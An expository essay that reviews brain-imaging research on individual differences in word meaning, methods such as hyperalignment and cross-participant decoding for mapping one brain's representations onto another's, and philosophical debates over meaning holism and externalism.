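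A personal component need not reflect meaning, since the same procedure identified 22.1% of people from their responses to loudness. Brains differ in their folds and blood vessels, and those differences stay the same from one story to the next. The researchers also cleaned the scans with a model that learned each person's layout of activity from all four stories, which could have made scans from the same person more similar. But concreteness identified people better than loudness did in several regions, including two on the left side of the brain that are important for language. That is hard to explain if the method picked up only anatomy.

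### Matching brain patterns to what people think

More convincing evidence comes from studies in which a person's brain activity matches what that person says or judges. Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, scanned people on two separate days while they looked at pictures of objects. Some of the photographs came from the participants' own lives and others were unfamiliar, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Do you see what I see* (2014). The researchers used the scans to work out how similar each person's brain patterns for different objects were to one another. Because this method only compares patterns within one brain, it doesn't require matching voxels between brains.

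Each person's table was stable across the two days and differed from other people's. This was true both in a high-level visual region that helps people recognise objects and in the early visual cortex, which responds mostly to simple features such as edges. A stable and unique similarity structure can therefore arise before a person has recognised anything.

The participants also judged how alike the objects were. The tables from the high-level region predicted these judgements and, when the objects were personally meaningful, even predicted how one person's judgements differed from other people's. For example, almost anyone would say that two mugs are alike, but one person might also judge a certain mug to be similar to a certain kitchen because her grandmother used to drink from it there. Differences in blood vessels are unlikely to explain this result, since they would have no reason to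 affect such judgements. Charest and colleagues thus linked individual differences in brain activity to individual differences in how alike objects seem. But they used pictures of particular objects with a personal history, and a person's memories of her grandmother's mug may have little influence on what she understands by the word "mug".

*Decoding individual identity from brain activity elicited in imagining common experiences* (Anderson, McDermott and colleagues, 2020) used verbal prompts instead. The 26 participants, with an average age of 73, heard the names of 20 common scenarios, such as dancing, shopping and a wedding, and vividly imagined themselves in each. They described each scene in a sentence and rated it from 0 to 6 on 20 qualities related to the senses, movement, thought, emotion, time and place. Later, in the scanner, they saw each prompt five times and imagined the scenes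 again.

For each participant, the researchers used the descriptions and ratings to model how similar the 20 scenarios were to one another, across all 190 pairs. They turned each description into 300 numbers by adding up the embeddings of its main words, and combined the resulting similarities with those from the ratings. If someone imagined dancing while doing the housework, dancing and housework would be unusually similar in her model. For comparison, they averaged the models of everyone else. They then calculated how similar the participant's brain activity was between scenarios in each of 90 regions, and checked which model those similarities resembled more. People's own models predicted their brain activity better than other people's models did.

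Scanner noise can't explain this, because the models came from what the participants had said before the scan. But the instructions asked for personal scenes, and the participants gave an average rating of 5.5 out of 6 for how far the scenes had really happened to them. Someone who hears "wedding" in conversation may not think of any particular wedding. Anderson and colleagues therefore found good evidence for the association claim, at least when people dwell on a word, though everyone in the study presumably agreed about what a wedding is.

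Listening to a story is closer to ordinary use of language. Saalasti, Alho and colleagues (2019), in *Inferior parietal lobule and early visual areas support elicitation of individualized meanings*, scanned 16 women during an eight-minute story about daily events in a woman's life. Afterwards the women read the story in 128 short pieces and listed words for what had come to mind when they heard each piece. The researchers scored how similar the first three words were for every pair of women. Pairs with more similar words had more similar brain activity over the course of the story in parts of the parietal lobe and at the back of the visual cortex, perhaps because listeners were picturing the scenes.

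One of the study's checks makes the result harder to interpret. Pairs who listed similar words for the first half of the story also had similar activity during the second half, in part of the same parietal region. Particular words in the first half can't have caused that similarity, so some of it may come from more general similarities between the listeners, such as how closely they follow a story or how readily they form images. Five of the women had also read the story once before they heard it.

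### Measuring how far one brain departs from the rest

In the preprint *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain*, Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Dupré la Tour and Gallant (2025) returned to the approach of the 2016 maps, which Gallant had also worked on, this time to measure differences between people. Twenty-four people listened to about two hours of stories, and the researchers used models of each person's voxels to infer how that person's brain represented hundreds of concepts.

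If Ann and Ben were two of the listeners, subtracting his weights from hers at every position would mix differences in what their brains represent with differences in where they represent it, because a given spot in her brain may have the same function as a neighbouring spot in his. The preprint's method therefore ignores position during the comparison. Nastase (2025) explains his understanding of the method in *Open review of Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues*. Each voxel has a list of weights, so it is a point in a space with one dimension for every feature in the model. All of Ann's voxels form a cloud of points, and all the voxels of the other 23 people form a second, larger cloud. The researchers describe each cloud by its centre and its spread in every direction, as a multivariate Gaussian distribution. They then use a mathematical technique called optimal transport to find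 the way of turning Ann's cloud into the group's cloud that moves her points as little as possible overall.

With a single feature, the calculation is simple. Let the feature be how strongly a voxel responds to words about people, and let x be the value for one of Ann's voxels. If her voxels have mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and the group's have m₂ and s₂, the voxel moves to

T(x) = m₂ + (s₂ / s₁) × (x − m₁)

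Suppose Ann's voxels have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the group's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A value of 2 in Ann's voxels becomes 1, a value of 3 stays the same, and a value of 4 becomes 5. With hundreds of features, the rule works in the same way, using the means and the relations between all the features.

The method records where in the brain each voxel came from, so researchers can draw the movements on a map of Ann's cortex. The map shows where her tuning differs most from what the group would suggest, and towards which concepts it moves. Researchers call the measure distributional explained variance.

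The method has odd consequences, which Nastase raises as questions. Shuffling the positions of the group's voxels would not change the result. A voxel at the back of Ann's brain could be closest to a voxel from the front of somebody else's. Because the rule depends on Ann's whole cloud, a change in the tuning of one region alters how far voxels in other regions move. The measure can therefore show that an unusual share of Ann's cortex responds to talk about people, but it would not detect that she had the usual responses in unusual places.

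The researchers found systematic differences between listeners who had all heard the same stories. The differences were greatest in regions that represent social information, which the researchers suggest is because these regions are thought to combine what people perceive with their own beliefs and experiences. This fits the idea that people's conceptions of "aunt" or "betrayal" vary more than their conceptions of "four".

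But part of the regional result could come from the method. Before the comparison, the researchers scaled each voxel's weights by how well the model predicted that voxel. Nastase points out that poor prediction pulls a voxel's weights towards zero, which may reduce how far those weights can shift. Stories are full of people, and the strongest dimension in the 2016 maps was the social one. If the model works especially well in social regions, their voxels have larger weights and more room to differ. Nastase recommends repeating the analysis with a weaker model, such as one based on speech sounds, to see whether the differences shrink or move elsewhere. He also recommends estimating the weights separately from each half of the stories, to see how well each person's two sets agree.

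He expects many readers to ask how the differences relate to behaviour, which the researchers did not test, and he admits that he isn't sure what test he would request. One option would be to ask the listeners how similar various concepts are, as Charest and colleagues did. If Ann's cortex gives an unusual amount of space to one group of social concepts, her judgements about those concepts should be unusual too. Until somebody does this, the link between the differences and how people think remains a conjecture. The researchers write in their abstract that the differences "may reflect cognitive traits unique to each person", but Gallant Lab's summary of *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* (2025) omits the word "may".

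### The dispute over abstract words

In Wang and Bi's *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, people's responses to abstract words varied more than their responses to concrete words, both in brain scans and in the 20 participants' ratings of how the words relate to each other. This is what we would expect if shared physical objects keep people's conceptions of concrete words similar. The study used 90 Chinese nouns, which Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90* describes as ranging from physical objects to social, emotional and logical concepts, such as "relationship" and "effect".

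Botch and Finn object that Wang and Bi did not test whether each person's responses were stable. Noise lowers the match between two people even if their underlying patterns are as similar as ever. By a standard formula,

observed match = true match × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where a person's reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing in that person. Suppose that Ann's and Ben's true patterns correlate at 0.6 for both "hammer" and "relationship". If each of them has a reliability of 0.5 for "hammer" and 0.2 for "relationship", a researcher will observe matches of 0.30 and 0.12. It will look as if Ann and Ben differ more over relationships, but only the noise is different.

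Botch and Finn took the 187 most concrete and 187 most abstract nouns from the four stories and estimated a separate brain pattern for each class. Responses to abstract nouns varied more between people, but they also varied more within each person from story to story. In the average brain region, the concrete pattern identified 14% of people and the abstract pattern identified 6.4%. The concrete pattern was significantly more reliable in 36% of regions, and the abstract pattern was more reliable in none. They conclude that the variability of abstract words comes less from individual differences in meaning than from a general instability.

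Concrete words were both more alike across people and more distinctive of each person. Both can be true because distinctiveness depends on how much better a person's patterns match her own across stories than they match other people's. For example, if her concrete patterns match her own at 0.30 and other people's at 0.20, while her abstract patterns match at 0.07 and 0.05, the concrete words have both the higher match with other people (0.20 against 0.05) and the larger gap (0.10 against 0.02).

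They also sorted each class of nouns into three groups of related words, such as one with "bread" and "cheese". In a language model's embeddings, the concrete groups were farther apart than the abstract groups. In the brain the pattern was reversed, and a person's responses to two different concrete groups were more alike than her responses to the same abstract group in two stories. The researchers think concrete words produce similar responses because people can picture what the words stand for. But this similarity means that much of the stability they found comes from concreteness in general. A person might respond in her own stable way to anything she can picture, without having her own understanding of a particular word such as "bread".

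Instability within a person isn't necessarily noise either. "Plan" may evoke different thoughts in a story about a holiday than in one about a robbery. In *Narrative "twist" shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features*, Sava-Segal, Grall and Finn (2026) had people listen twice to a story with a plot twist in the middle, and found that a person's responses to the same words shifted with their interpretation. The four stories in the earlier study shared few words, so Botch and Finn had little opportunity to check whether abstract words are stable when the context stays the same.

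The latest results contradict the basic finding that people agree less about abstract words. In a conference abstract, *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026) analysed three experiments in which 44, 44 and 23 participants rated how familiar they were with nouns while in the scanner. For each of the 806 nouns, the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, which is high if activity rises and falls in the same places in everybody's brain, and then correlated this measure with the nouns' concreteness. In the default mode network, a set of regions that are active during introspection and that include several of the 2016 atlas's main areas for social words, the correlations were −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38, so people's brain responses were more alike for abstract nouns. Squaring these correlations shows that concreteness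 accounted for about 42%, 21% and 14% of the variation between nouns in how alike people's responses were.

The correlations were also negative across the whole cortex and in the regions where each participant's own responses were most reliable. They stayed negative after the researchers controlled for word length, word frequency, the age at which people learn the word and the variety of contexts it appears in. Mazurchuk and colleagues propose that abstract words also depend on experience, but of emotions and social life instead of sights, sounds and handling objects. When they scored the nouns by the balance between these two kinds of experience, the brain map for this score had a correlation of 0.91 with the map for concreteness.

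| | Wang and Bi | Botch and Finn | Mazurchuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 45 | 44, 44 and 23 |
| Words | 90 Chinese nouns | 374 nouns within four English stories | 806 nouns |
| Situation | single words | listening to stories | rating the familiarity of single nouns |
| Unit of comparison | each word | all concrete or all abstract nouns together | each word |
| Same person compared with herself | no | yes, across stories in one session | used to select some regions |
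| Abstract words | less agreement between people | less agreement between people and within each person | more agreement between people |

Mazurchuk and colleagues have by far the most words, and their three datasets agree, so a fluke is unlikely. But their abstract is short, and a high intraclass correlation can arise in two ways. "Justice" may produce its own pattern, shared by everyone. Or all abstract nouns may activate the same social and emotional regions in everyone, in which case each would score high even if nobody's brain distinguished "justice" from "mercy". The task could contribute to this second effect, because deciding whether a word is familiar takes much less thought about its meaning than following a story does. Noisier responses to concrete nouns could also explain the result, since choosing reliable regions doesn't guarantee equally reliable responses to every noun. Noise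 in the responses to abstract nouns couldn't, because it would have lowered the agreement.

Wang and Bi found the same trend in ratings as in scans. This is an advantage because scanner noise does not affect ratings, although people may also rate abstract words less consistently. With 20 participants and 90 nouns, their study is also the most likely of the three to have results that depend on which people and words it included. The three groups may also have measured different quantities. How closely two people agree on the relations between "justice" and other words is a separate question from whether the word activates the same places in their brains, as the example of Ann's and Ben's codes for "photon" showed.

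All three teams also treated abstractness as a property of the word. Botch and Finn used the same published ratings as Mazurchuk and colleagues, in which each word's score is an average over at least 25 people. *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement on research into abstract concepts, warns that such averages hide differences between individuals. "Photon" may be abstract for most people but fairly concrete for someone who works with light detectors every day.

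Researchers could settle the matter by scanning the same people on several days with the same nouns, presented once alone and once in sentences that keep the context constant. For each noun, such as "justice", they would compare the brain pattern of one participant, Ann, with her own from another day, with that of another participant, Ben, and with Ben's patterns for other equally abstract nouns. The last comparison measures the general response to abstract words, which they could subtract. If abstract words have personal meanings, Ann's pattern should then match her own well and Ben's badly. If the words are merely unstable, it should match both badly. If Mazurchuk and colleagues are right in the stronger sense, her pattern should still resemble Ben's after the subtraction. The participants would also judge how the nouns relate to each other, so that the researchers could check whether peculiarities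 in Ann's brain patterns correspond to peculiarities in her judgements.

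## Can one brain's representations be translated into another's?

The same function can lie in slightly different spots in Ann's and Ben's brains, so researchers comparing them have to decide which points correspond. Usually, they use software to warp both brains to a standard anatomical shape. This works for large regions, but not for the fine pattern within them. In 2011, James Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment, which matches brains by how they respond rather than by anatomical location. It systematically finds an alignment map like the quarter turn that carried Ann's codes onto Ben's.

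### Recovering the turn from two words

Ann's codes are (3, 0) for "photon", (2, 1) for "wave" and (0, 3) for "cat". Suppose a researcher knows Ben's codes for only two of the words, (0, 3) for "photon" and (−1, 2) for "wave", and wants to predict his code for "cat". She looks for a rule that carries Ann's codes onto Ben's without changing any distances, so the candidates are rotations and mirror reflections. A rotation by the angle θ moves the point (x, y) to

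(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

For "photon" this gives (3 cos θ, 3 sin θ), which has to equal (0, 3). So cos θ is 0 and sin θ is 1, and the rotation is a quarter turn that moves (x, y) to (−y, x). A reflection that swaps the two coordinates would also move (3, 0) to (0, 3), so the researcher needs a second word to rule it out. The reflection would move Ann's "wave" to (1, 2), but the quarter turn moves it to (−1, 2), which is Ben's code for "wave". The researcher can then apply the quarter turn to Ann's "cat" and predict (−3, 0), which matches Ben's code.

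Suppose that Ben first heard of quantum physics through Schrödinger's cat, and that his code for "cat" is (−2, 1), closer to his other two codes. The prediction is still (−3, 0), so it misses by √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. This error is the individual part of Ben's code, which the researcher can't get by turning Ann's. In a real experiment, the error would count as individual only if a second scan of Ben showed it too.

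The leftover also depends on which words she uses to find the map. If (a₁, a₂) is Ann's code for a word and (b₁, b₂) is Ben's, the rotation with the smallest total squared error satisfies

tan θ = Σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁) / Σ(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)

With all three words, the sums are 9 + 5 + 6 = 20 and 0 + 0 + 3 = 3, so the best rotation is about 81.5 degrees.

| Word | Error of the map from "photon" and "wave" (90°) | Error of the map from all three words (81.5°) |
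|---|---|---|
| photon | 0 | 0.45 |
| wave | 0 | 0.33 |
| cat | 1.41 | 1.11 |

The second map makes Ben look slightly unusual about everything and less unusual about cats, so researchers derive the map from one set of data and test it on another.

### Aligning whole brains

Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, describe how the method works with thousands of voxels. Each person watches the same film in the scanner, and the responses form a table, B, with a row for each moment and a column for each voxel. The computer looks for a transformation, R, for each person that brings everybody's transformed tables as close as possible to their average:

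M = (B₁R₁ + B₂R₂ + … + B_N R_N) / N

The average and the transformations depend on each other, so the computer works in rounds. In *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, the first person's responses to a nature documentary served as the initial reference. The computer rotated a second person's responses to match them, averaged the two sets, and did the same for the rest of the group. It then aligned everyone's responses again to the resulting template. Each axis of the final common space is a weighted mixture of neighbouring voxels, with weights that differ from person to person, so the axes don't correspond to places in the brain.

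A film is useful because it puts the brain into many different states. Maps based on a few kinds of picture may work for the experiment they came from, but they work poorly for others.

In one test, a computer has to identify which short segment of a film someone is watching by comparing her brain responses with other people's. Guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. Using one small patch of cortex at a time, the computer was right 1.0% of the time on average with anatomical alignment and 13.7% with hyperalignment. Larger regions give higher accuracy with either method. Maps derived from a film also worked for still pictures of faces, animals and objects. The computer identified these pictures at least as well from other people's aligned data as from the person's own, because a group supplies more data than one person can.

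Hyperalignment also made people's similarity structures more alike, raising the average correlation between two people from 0.21 to 0.32. A single rotation couldn't do this, because it leaves all distances unchanged, but the whole-brain version combines maps for many overlapping patches and so moves information between neighbouring patches. Two people's similarity structures can therefore look different partly because researchers have compared pieces of tissue that don't quite correspond. Studies that compare similarity structures region by region, as Charest and colleagues did, may overestimate individual differences.

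The leftover differences were smaller after hyperalignment, but in 82% of the patches they were also more consistent between independent sets of data. Haxby and colleagues report that these leftover differences predict differences in general intelligence better than the differences between anatomically aligned brains do. So part of what is left over is a stable feature of the person, like Ben's "cat", although responses to a film involve much more than word meanings.

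### Decoding a stranger's words

For some purposes, anatomical alignment is enough. In *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation* (2010), Just, Cherkassky and colleagues showed eleven people 60 printed nouns, such as "carrot", "hammer" and "apartment", six times each, and asked them to think about the properties of each object. A computer then ranked the 60 words by how well each fitted a new scan. A score of 1 means the right word always came first, and guessing gives 0.5. The average score was 0.724 when the computer had learned from the same person's other scans, and 0.720 when it had learned only from the other ten people. At either score, the right word comes 17th or 18th on average.

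The near tie doesn't mean the brains were interchangeable. The computer had data from six presentations of each word for each of the ten other people, but from only four for the person herself. Part of the success also came from differences in word length, such as between "refrigerator" and "cat". With a person's own data, voxels that responded to word length scored 0.663 by themselves, almost as high as the 0.676 from all the voxels chosen for their relation to meaning. Just and colleagues also excluded six volunteers whose responses were too unstable.

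A further test gives better evidence of shared meaning. The computer predicted one person's responses to two words without using any of that person's scans or anyone's responses to those words. It used only the words' lengths and other people's ratings of how strongly the words related to eating, shelter and handling. It matched the words to the right scans 76.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Broad features of meaning such as these therefore occupy similar places in different brains, as the atlas by Huth and colleagues also suggested.

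Decoding connected speech requires more detail. For *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023), three people each listened to sixteen hours of stories in a scanner. The researchers built a model for each person that predicted how that person's brain would respond to any sequence of words. To decode a new scan, they used a language model to generate possible continuations of the text. The person's own model predicted the brain's response to each one, and the decoder kept those whose predicted responses were closest to the scan. The output usually preserved the gist but changed the wording. When a speaker said that she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about someone who hadn't even started learning to drive. When the researchers decoded a person's scans using other people's data,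 with the brains aligned only by anatomy, the results were barely better than chance.

A functional map, which matches brains by their responses, makes it possible to transfer a decoder from one person to another. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2024), Tang and Huth trained a decoder on some participants and transferred it to another by aligning their responses to stories and films. The journal version, *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025), tests whether this works without any language data from the new person, because people who can't speak often have trouble understanding speech too. About an hour of silent films was enough for the decoder to produce text related in meaning to the stories the new person heard, so the map must have carried over something more general than responses to the sounds of words. The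 decoder still captured only the gist, so the participants could still differ in many finer ways.

Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, applied the approach to maps of what each voxel responds to. Four people took turns as the new participant, while the other three served as references. The researchers used five hours of stories to learn how the features of words predict the references' responses. They then used a small set of shared stories or films to learn how the references' responses predict the new person's, and multiplied the two sets of weights:

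features → reference brains → new brain

They checked the result on another five hours of the new person's data. The combined model was more accurate than one trained only on the same small amount of data from that person, and it improved with more reference participants and more data from each.

However, other people's data can't fully replace a person's own. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of data from each of eight people and found that recording one person for longer improved decoding more than adding data from other people.

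### A language model as the common space

Hyperalignment usually relies on people seeing or hearing the same thing, so it is hard to use for conversation. Every conversation is different, and the two people are doing different things at any moment. Zada, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) addressed this by relating both brains to a language model in *A shared model-based linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts*. They recorded five pairs of epilepsy patients, who had electrodes on their brains for medical reasons, as they talked face to face. About half the words occurred only once in a conversation.

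The language model, GPT-2, supplied an embedding for each word in its context. The researchers learned one set of weights to predict the speaker's brain activity from these embeddings, and another to predict the listener's. The speaker's weights successfully predicted the listener's activity in parts of the conversation that the researchers had not used to learn the weights. As expected, the embeddings predicted the speaker's activity best about a quarter of a second before she began a word, and the listener's about a quarter of a second after. They also predicted activity across the two brains better than descriptions of the words' grammar or of how the mouth forms their sounds.

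An earlier version, *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* (2023), also reports that embeddings that reflected context linked the two brains more strongly than embeddings that gave "cold" the same numbers whether it described a temperature or a personality. The link therefore depends partly on what a word means in its sentence.

But the method uses the same embedding of each word in the transcript for both people, so it can find only what their brains have in common with the text. It can't show, for example, that "betrayal" reminds the speaker of her divorce and the listener of a spy novel.

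Some of the difference between a speaker and a listener could come from their roles. In *Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) scanned 30 pairs of people talking to each other from separate scanners. They compared a model that used the same weights for a person's speaking and listening with one that could use different weights. In the language regions they examined, they attributed 80% of the predictive performance to tuning that speaking and listening share. The exceptions were mainly regions that process sounds or move the mouth. So when Ann says a word and Ben hears it, their different roles probably explain only a small part of any mismatch in the higher language regions.

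A language model trained on one language can also help predict the brain responses of people who speak another. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used scans of 49 English, 35 Chinese and just under 30 French speakers who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own languages. For example, they learned to predict an English listener's responses from the embeddings of a model trained only on English, then compared these predictions, sentence by sentence, with the average responses of the French and Chinese listeners. The predictions matched these responses in much the same regions as they did for other English listeners, and were weaker mainly in areas that process speech sounds.

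This is strong evidence that much of the response to a story doesn't depend on its language. It doesn't show that individuals understand the story alike, because averaging over a group removes most individual differences. Zada and colleagues also point out that the book is a children's story and that professional translators tried to preserve its meaning. What carries over may also include more than meaning. When the researchers fed translations into a multilingual model, embeddings from languages related to a listener's own generally predicted her responses better than those from distant languages, even though the sentences were supposed to mean the same thing.

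### Matching without knowing any pairs

All these methods start from known pairs. The researcher knows that Ann and Ben were watching the same scene, or that the speaker and listener were dealing with the same word. In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (2002), Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky asked whether a computer could find the pairs from the similarity structures alone.

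Suppose Ben's three original codes have lost their labels and are called P, Q and R. P and Q are √2 apart, Q and R are √8 apart, and P and R are √18 apart. There are six ways to pair "photon", "wave" and "cat" with these codes. Ann's "photon" and "wave" are √2 apart, so they must match P and Q in some order, and "cat" must match R. Her "photon" is √18 from "cat", so "photon" matches P and "wave" matches Q. Only one of the six pairings fits, so the researcher can translate Ben's codes without knowing beforehand what any of them means.

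If all three items are equally far apart for both people, all six pairings fit perfectly. More precise measurements wouldn't help, because the structure is symmetrical. Only outside information could identify the right one. One known pair would reduce the six possibilities to two, and a second would leave one. In Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations, a program could often translate from internal relations alone, but a little outside information made those relations considerably more useful.

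Real similarity structures contain many items and are seldom symmetrical. In *Learning as the unsupervised alignment of conceptual systems* (2020), Brett Roads and Bradley Love compared how concepts relate in text with how they relate in images. The more concepts a pairing matched correctly, the better the two similarity structures tended to agree. A learner could use this agreement to connect words with things, though finding the best pairing is much harder than recognising it. Ten items allow 3,628,800 pairings, and with noisy data a wrong one may fit slightly better than the right one.

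Genji Kawakita and colleagues applied the idea to Locke's question about colour in *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025). They collected judgements of how similar 93 colours look to each other. These colours form 4,278 pairs, too many for one person to judge comfortably, so the researchers combined many people's judgements into group tables. A computer then searched for the best match between two groups' tables without using the colours' labels. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to match the colours one to one, so it used a form of optimal transport that allows partial matches at first and gradually settles on an answer.

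For groups of people with typical colour vision, the computer matched red with red and blue with blue. It could not align these groups with people who were colour-blind. For colour-blind people, colours must be related to each other differently, not just swapped, because if they were only swapped, the computer would have found a close match that paired the wrong colours.

The result for typical vision also counts against some versions of Locke's worry. If everyone's colours formed a perfectly symmetrical structure, one person could see red where another saw green and no table of similarities would reveal it. The actual structure is asymmetrical enough for a computer to tell the colours apart by their similarities. But two groups can match even if some of their members don't, and people's experiences could still differ in a way that leaves all the similarities unchanged.

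### When one brain's code changes

Even a single brain may need a map between its earlier and later representations. Carl Schoonover and colleagues recorded activity in the same region of the smell cortex in mice over several weeks for *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021). The cells that responded to a given smell gradually changed. A computer program trained to identify smells from the first day's activity did little better than chance after 32 days. Teaching the mice to fear a smell didn't stabilise the responses to it. Daily exposure to a smell slowed the drift, but it sped up again when the exposure stopped.

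A brain can presumably represent the same smell with different activity at different times, as long as the parts that use this activity adjust to the changes. So even a single brain can keep a concept without keeping the same code. Haxby and colleagues likewise suggest that the responses of individual cells or voxels may fluctuate while the population preserves the information.

Human brain responses to words may not drift as fast as mouse brain responses to smells. Drift varies between brain regions, and an fMRI voxel pools so many cells that its overall response could stay steady while the responses of individual cells change.

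### Translation that works in only one direction

A map that predicts new responses shows that two brains' representations are systematically related. How similar they must be for the map to work depends on the kind of map. A rotation keeps all distances, so it works only if the two similarity structures match. Tang and Huth's maps use regression, which can also stretch and shrink distances. Suppose "wave" and "particle" produce very different responses in the physicist and almost the same response in the novelist. If the novelist's small difference is reliable, a regression could enlarge it until it matches the physicist's. The map's success would then show that both brains make the distinction, but not how much smaller the difference is in the novelist's brain.

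Regression can't recover a distinction from the responses of a brain that doesn't make it. A physicist distinguishes a particle's spin from its orbital angular momentum, but a novelist may never have heard of either. If the novelist's brain responds identically to both terms, no map can turn that one response into the physicist's two. A map from the physicist to the novelist could still work perfectly, because it would only have to turn both of the physicist's responses into the novelist's one. Researchers who want to know whether two people understand a term alike should therefore test maps in both directions. Success in both would show only that the responses have matching structure, and whether that is enough for shared meaning is partly a philosophical question.

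## Do different associations make different meanings?

The physicist connects "quantum mechanics" with equations and experiments, and the novelist connects it with parallel worlds and a cat. If all of these links help to fix what the term means, the two of them mean different things by it. Semantic holists hold that all the links matter, or very many of them. In its strictest form their view leads to the conclusion that people never share a meaning at all:

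1. What a person means by a word depends at least partly on its links to her other words and beliefs.
2. If some of these links help to fix the meaning, all of them do.
3. Any difference in the links makes a difference to the meaning.
4. No two people have exactly the same beliefs, so no word has exactly the same links for both of them.
5. Therefore no two people mean exactly the same thing by any word.

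Associations link even words that seem unrelated. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), "squirrel" leads to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia", and similar chains connect every word to every other. If a physicist learns something new about Australia, the meaning of everything she says about quantum mechanics changes slightly too.

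Nobody doubts that people's beliefs differ. The controversial claims are that all the links count and that any difference in them matters.

### Quine's route to holism and Block's defence

The best-known reasons for holism come from the philosopher W. V. Quine, above all from his 1951 essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". Quine argued that evidence never tests a statement in isolation from others. In 2011, for example, physicists measured neutrinos, very light particles, that seemed to travel from Switzerland to Italy faster than light. This conflicted with relativity only if the physicists were right about the clocks, the distance and the equipment, and they eventually traced the result to a badly connected cable. The logical positivists, an earlier school, had held that a sentence's meaning is the way one would confirm it. As Block explains in *Holism* (1998), anyone who accepts both ideas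 has to conclude that the meaning of each sentence depends on many others.

Few philosophers now accept the positivists' account of meaning. But Quine also attacked the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. "Bachelors are unmarried" looks analytic, and "bachelors dislike commitment" looks synthetic. If there is no real difference between the two, it seems arbitrary to count the link from "bachelor" to "unmarried" as part of the word's meaning but not the link to "dislikes commitment". This argument is the main support for the claim that if some links are part of a word's meaning, all of them are.

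The way people learn science also makes holism plausible. Block points out that students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, along with ways of solving problems. They can't learn these terms from definitions in words they already understand, because no such definitions exist. The same is true of "state", "observable" and "measurement" in quantum mechanics.

Block has defended holism about one component of meaning, narrow content, which depends only on what is inside a person. He imagines twins who grow up in different communities, one where "grug" refers to beer and one where it refers to whisky. At ten, the twins are internally identical, so "grug" has the same narrow content for both. By twelve, each has learned the ordinary facts about grug, including how to translate the word into English, and the narrow contents plausibly differ. If so, ordinary learning has changed them,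 and Block infers that almost any substantial new information will do the same. His opponents can reply that learning that grug is beer comes close to learning a definition, and that a more ordinary fact, such as the price of beer, might not have changed the narrow content.

### What holism would make impossible

Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr argued for years about whether quantum mechanics gives a complete description of the world. If their different beliefs gave "quantum mechanics" different meanings, Einstein was not denying what Bohr asserted, and both could have been right. The American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised objections like this in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). The same problem affects agreement, because two people who accept the same sentence would still mean different things by it. People could not change their minds either. If a physicist came to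 believe in parallel worlds, the sentence she now accepted would mean something different from the one she used to reject.

Informative communication would also be impossible, strictly speaking. A listener could understand the novelist only if he already had all her beliefs, and then she could tell him nothing new.

Fodor and Lepore's objection about psychology concerns generalisations across people, such as the rule that thirsty people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them will usually try to drink it. The rule is useful because many people can have that belief. If each person's belief had its own content, the rule would apply to one person at one moment. In his 1998 book *Concepts*, Fodor therefore required any theory of concepts to allow that many people can share the same concepts and often do.

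Block answers that psychological laws need not mention particular beliefs. For example, it could be a law that, for any goal and any action, a person who wants the goal and believes the action is required for it will try to perform the action. Two people could obey this law without ever having the same goal. Block compares minds to computers, whose behaviour follows laws even though their complete internal states seldom recur. He concedes that any particular holistic state of mind will be rare and short-lived.

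His reply may save psychology, but it doesn't explain how Einstein could contradict Bohr. Holists still need either some part of meaning that the two men shared or an account of disagreement that doesn't require people to mean the same thing by their words.

### Meaning that depends on the world and on experts

Externalists deny that a person's own associations determine what her words mean. In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its lakes and taps contain XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, an Earthling and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and images in connection with "water". Putnam held that the Earthling's word still referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. If he was right, two people can have the same associations with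 a word and mean different things by it.

Putnam also argued that differences in knowledge need not prevent people from sharing a meaning. He said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on other speakers who could. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Burge's patient, who thought his arthritis had spread to his thigh, similarly relied on his doctor. Putnam's original argument concerned what words refer to, and Burge extended the conclusion to what people think.

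On this view, the novelist means quantum mechanics by "quantum mechanics" because she uses the physicists' term and intends to talk about what they talk about. Her belief that the theory makes everything uncertain is therefore false, rather than true of some different theory of her own. This might not hold for someone who sells "quantum healing" and doesn't care how physicists use "quantum". If he refuses every correction, there is much less reason to think that physicists' usage determines what he means.

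Some philosophers object that the patient's belief is about a word, because he thinks he has whatever ailment doctors call "arthritis". On this view, thoughts could still depend only on what is inside a person's head. Burge replied that ordinary beliefs about one's joints are not beliefs about language. The patient may worry about his thigh without thinking about the word at all.

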